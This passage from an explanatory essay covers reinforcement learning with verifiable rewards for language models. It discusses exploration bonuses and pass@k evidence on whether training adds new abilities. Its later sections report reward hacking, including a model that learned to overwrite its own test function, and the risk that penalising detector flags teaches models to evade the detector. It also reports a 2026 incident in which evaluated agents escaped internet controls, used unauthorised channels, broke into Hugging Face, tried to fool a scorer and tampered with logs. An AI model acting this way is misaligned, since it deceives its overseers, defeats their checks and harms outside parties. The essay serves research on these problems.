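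This bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve its test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewards the model for repeating wrong answers too often. Repetition helps a robot estimate the risk of falling from the ledge, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time. Their better version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times and a negative one after that. This version improved test results for both models they trained.

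They also tried a penalty for repeating an answer within the current group of attempts. With this penalty, eight attempts at an unsolved problem contained 5.39 different answers on average, compared with 4.81 under plain GRPO and 4.86 with the adjusted count bonus. On solved problems, all three methods gave about 2.3. The count bonus was better at finding solutions during training, and the repetition penalty was better at keeping the finished model's attempts varied.

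Both methods need answers that a program can compare, and neither distinguishes between different ways of reaching the same answer. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) has another language model sort the attempts by strategy and makes larger updates for correct attempts that use a rare strategy. In the earlier example, this would help the model keep using geometry.

### New abilities or better odds?

Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, one original model beat its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256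 attempts.

They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, without adding new kinds of reasoning. As evidence, they found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked only two problems. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the model could solve.

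*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. The original model solved all of them within 64 attempts and 23.5% with one. Much of the improvement from short training came from presenting answers in the required format. A further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format, so longer training somewhat improved the model's reasoning.

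Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256, the estimated chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, doesn't show that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it still makes the model's attempts less varied and can make it fail on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, single-attempt success on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

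Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number stopped being solvable. Luck could explain part of this. If a model has a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and the same model will then solve the problem within the next 256 attempts about 40% of the time.

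Their second experiment is more convincing. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on hard benchmarks. GRPO would make no update on these problems, so the training presumably worked by making wrong answers less likely, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a partly trained model. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning mostly made it more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can combine skills into new strategies, but only if the model has already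 learned the basic skills.

Current RLVR seems mostly to make models more reliable at what they can already do, though it adds some new abilities under favourable conditions. The distinction matters less to users than to researchers. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2 is as good as a new ability for anyone who can't check 200 answers. A programmer with a reliable set of tests might do just as well with many attempts from the original model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers also report which problems a model could solve before training but not after.

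### Gamed tests

All of this assumes that passing the test means solving the problem, which is the third of the four premises behind goal rewards. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, list cases where this assumption failed in the training of leading commercial models. Models have flattered users, used test data to cheat on machine-learning tasks, and bypassed the programs meant to evaluate their code.

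Wong and colleagues reproduced the last problem in a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model earned 3 points for code that passed every test and 0.5 for code that ran, but it could overwrite the function that tested its code. Nobody told it about this loophole. Cheating became dominant in all ten training runs, which in most cases meant that solutions exploiting the loophole came to outnumber correct ones.

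Easier problems made cheating less common. The model initially solved 20% of the problems in the standard set and 49% in an easier one. With the easier set, cheating took over in six runs out of ten and began about 70 training steps later on average. This may be because the advantage formula favors a cheat less when other attempts in its group succeed. Ignoring the small reward for code that runs, a cheat has an advantage of 3.87 if the other 15 attempts in its group fail. If seven of them are correct, its advantage is only 1, and the update also strengthens the honest solutions.

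Wong and colleagues tested whether partial credit would help in the same way, by giving the model something to learn from besides cheating. They rewarded the model for each test its code passed instead of only for passing them all. Cheating took over slightly later, but the delay wasn't statistically significant, and the final amount of cheating was about the same. The trained models solved slightly more problems honestly, but responses in two runs with partial credit degenerated into very long, useless text.

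Partial credit changes how the reward ranks honest attempts, but a cheat still earns the full score and so scores higher than every incomplete solution. For example, suppose five honest attempts pass none of the tests, five pass 30%, five pass 60%, and one attempt cheats. The cheat's advantage is 2.25, which is less than the 3.87 it would have if only a full pass earned reward, but is by far the highest in the group.

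Developers can also use a detector to look for cheating during training, but penalising what the detector flags can teach a model to evade it instead of to stop cheating.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations of models with reduced safeguards. The agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

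Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

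METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing the answers, while Wong and colleagues describe it as an attempt to retrieve the answer key. Any account of motive depends on the agents' own records, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

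The break-in and the efforts to fool the scorer are well documented, but that goal rewards caused them is an inference. This is plausible because training that rewards high scores could teach an agent to study whatever produces the score, and Qwen3-4B learned to attack its tests under such a reward. However, the incident took place during evaluations, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which parts of the agents' earlier training led to it. The agents might also have focused on the scorer because of how the evaluation described their task. Wong and colleagues say only that reward hacking "has also been suggested as one explanation".

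According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of the cause would require independent researchers to run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed.
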